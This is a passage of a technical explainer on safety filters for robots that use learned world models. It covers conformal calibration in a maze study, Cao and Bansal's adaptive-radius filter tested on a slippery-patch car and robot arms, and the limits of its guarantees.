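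A filter can also miss a danger because the model's internal state leaves it out. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested this with a simulated ball in a maze. The ball's position and speed were always available, but a block in its way was visible only in the camera images. They compared three filters, each calibrated with conformal prediction to accept about 2% of unsafe actions:

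| Input to the filter | Unsafe actions accepted | Unsafe actions accepted when the block was the danger | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent state of the world model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30% | 39% |
| Latent state of a world model also trained on safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% | 32% |
| Output of a separate network trained only on safety labels | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16% | 72% |

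All three met the 2% target, within statistical error, even though the first filter could not detect the block, because the target is an average over all dangers, including the walls. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, the first filter never both accepted the safe action and refused the dangerous one. The separate network did so in 86% of pairs. With the separate network as its filter, the planner reached 72% of goals, the same as with no filter, so this filter prevented most collisions without reducing the number of goals reached.

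These results cover one maze and one world model. Mootz and colleagues calibrated the filters on random actions, so the 2% target may not hold for the actions that a planner or a trained policy chooses.

### Adjusting the filter to observed errors

If the engineer knows what might change in the real system, the filter can estimate it from data. *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* (Shih, Meier and Rai) trains a safety policy that takes physical parameters such as mass as input. During operation, the filter re-estimates these parameters from recent motion and recalculates which states are safe. The method reliably avoided obstacles with simulated quadrotors and robot arms, but it needs a model with such parameters, and a learned simulator usually has none.

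Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, react to the prediction error itself. At every step, their method goes through the following:

1. It measures the distance between the state the model predicted and the state it infers from the latest observation.
2. It uses past distances to set a radius around the next predicted state.
3. It searches within that radius for the state with the lowest safety value.
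4. If that value is at or below the threshold, the filter takes over from the policy.

The radius comes from *adaptive conformal inference*, a version of conformal prediction that adjusts as it runs. It aims for a chosen share α of errors to exceed the radius. At step *t* it uses a working value αₜ and sets the radius so that about a share 1−αₜ of past errors would have fallen inside. It then updates the working value:

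$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda\,(\alpha-\text{miss}_t),$$

where missₜ is 1 if the error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. Cao and Bansal use α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, so every miss lowers αₜ by 0.04 and every hit raises it by 0.01. Starting from 0.2, five misses in a row bring αₜ to zero, and the radius grows to a fixed maximum. That maximum comes from earlier recordings and keeps the search away from states that make no physical sense.

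In the braking example, suppose the radius includes states half a metre closer to the wall. The lowest value then drops from 0.67 metres to 0.17, which is below the threshold, so the filter brakes.

### The slippery patch

Cao and Bansal first tested the method on a simulated car that has to steer around obstacles. They trained its world model on 1,500 drives, then added a slippery patch that multiplied the car's speed by 1.5. The prediction error rose sharply as the car entered the patch. The radius grew, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time.

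Three other filters failed to stop the car from crashing. One, from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters* (2025), treats a state as dangerous when the members of an ensemble disagree about it. Disagreement stayed below the filter's alarm level until the collision and was no higher inside the patch than outside. The car's position looked familiar, so all the members predicted the usual speed, much as Khan and Šiljak's predictors did on a slippery floor. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* reports a related failure in a driving simulator, where ensemble disagreement detected obstacles that had vanished from the model's predictions no better than chance.

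Another of the three, ACoFi, checks whether the learned safety values are consistent from one step to the next. Its warning signal stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the patch. The values came from the faulty model, so they could be consistent and still be wrong.

### A robot arm in simulation and on hardware

In a second simulated test, a robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With only the model's ordinary errors, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the others. Cao and Bansal then made the model worse by changing the length of its time step or feeding it old images. Under these conditions, their filter had the most successes, but the ensemble-based filter had fewer failures, largely because it treated so many states as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled. Unfinished runs also became more common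 with Cao and Bansal's filter, because the original policy had not learned to continue after an interruption.

The hardware test consisted of 480 runs in which an arm tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. It tried each of four filters on 20 recorded failures and 20 recorded successes under each of three conditions. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, Cao and Bansal's filter and the ensemble-based one prevented many failures, while the other two prevented few. When the images were ten steps (two thirds of a second) old, Cao and Bansal's filter prevented twice as many failures as the next best.

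With 20 recordings per case, one run changes a result by five percentage points. The arm also replayed recorded commands instead of running a policy that could react, so the test does not show whether the arm could have finished the task after an intervention.

The worst-case search brought the total computing time to 40 milliseconds per step, which was fast enough for an arm that receives 15 commands a second. A walking robot that receives 50 commands a second has only 20 milliseconds per step. But a model like RWM-U predicts quantities that the robot already measures or estimates, so the filter could compare predictions with measurements directly.

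### What the theorem covers

Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. Over T steps, the share of steps on which this happens is at most

$$\alpha+\alpha_{\text{traj}}+\frac{\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)+\lambda}{\lambda\,T}$$

with a probability of at least 1−α_cal. The engineer chooses α_traj and α_cal when setting the maximum radius.

With the hardware settings, both are 0.25 and the limit is 0.45 + 17/T. For a ten-second run of 150 steps, the theorem therefore guarantees, with 75% probability, that the error exceeds the radius on at most 56% of steps. The limit is uninformative for the first two seconds because it is above 100%.

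The theorem does not limit the number of collisions. The error could exceed the radius just when the arm is about to hit something. Even when the true state is inside the radius, the filter evaluates it using safety values learned from the wrong model. In the braking example, the search includes positions closer to the wall but still uses a braking deceleration of 6 m/s².

The maximum radius also depends on new runs resembling the recordings used to set it. A slippery patch breaks this condition, and the filter's own interventions can too. If the model's internal state leaves out an obstacle, as in the maze, the predicted and inferred states will both lack it, so the error may stay small. Cao and Bansal describe their method as reactive and say it provides no formal safety guarantees.

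### Errors that appear too late

A filter of this kind can respond only after a prediction has failed. Suppose a vehicle drives at 10 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s², and suddenly speeds up to 15 m/s on a slippery patch. Its stopping distance rises from 10 to 22.5 metres. If the patch begins 30 metres from the wall, the filter has about half a second to detect the error and start braking. If it begins 20 metres away, the vehicle can no longer stop in time when the error first appears.

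Overestimating the brakes is worse, because the model's predictions are exactly right until the late-braking policy brakes, and by then the real vehicle cannot stop in time. Tapping the pedal lightly beforehand would not reveal the error if the tyres slip only under full braking.

The filter also becomes less cautious while predictions are accurate. It starts with the maximum radius, when it has no data, and then reduces the radius. After a long drive on a dry road, the vehicle would reach the slippery patch with the filter close to its least cautious setting. An engineer could prevent this by setting a minimum radius, but the vehicle would then stay farther from obstacles on dry roads too.
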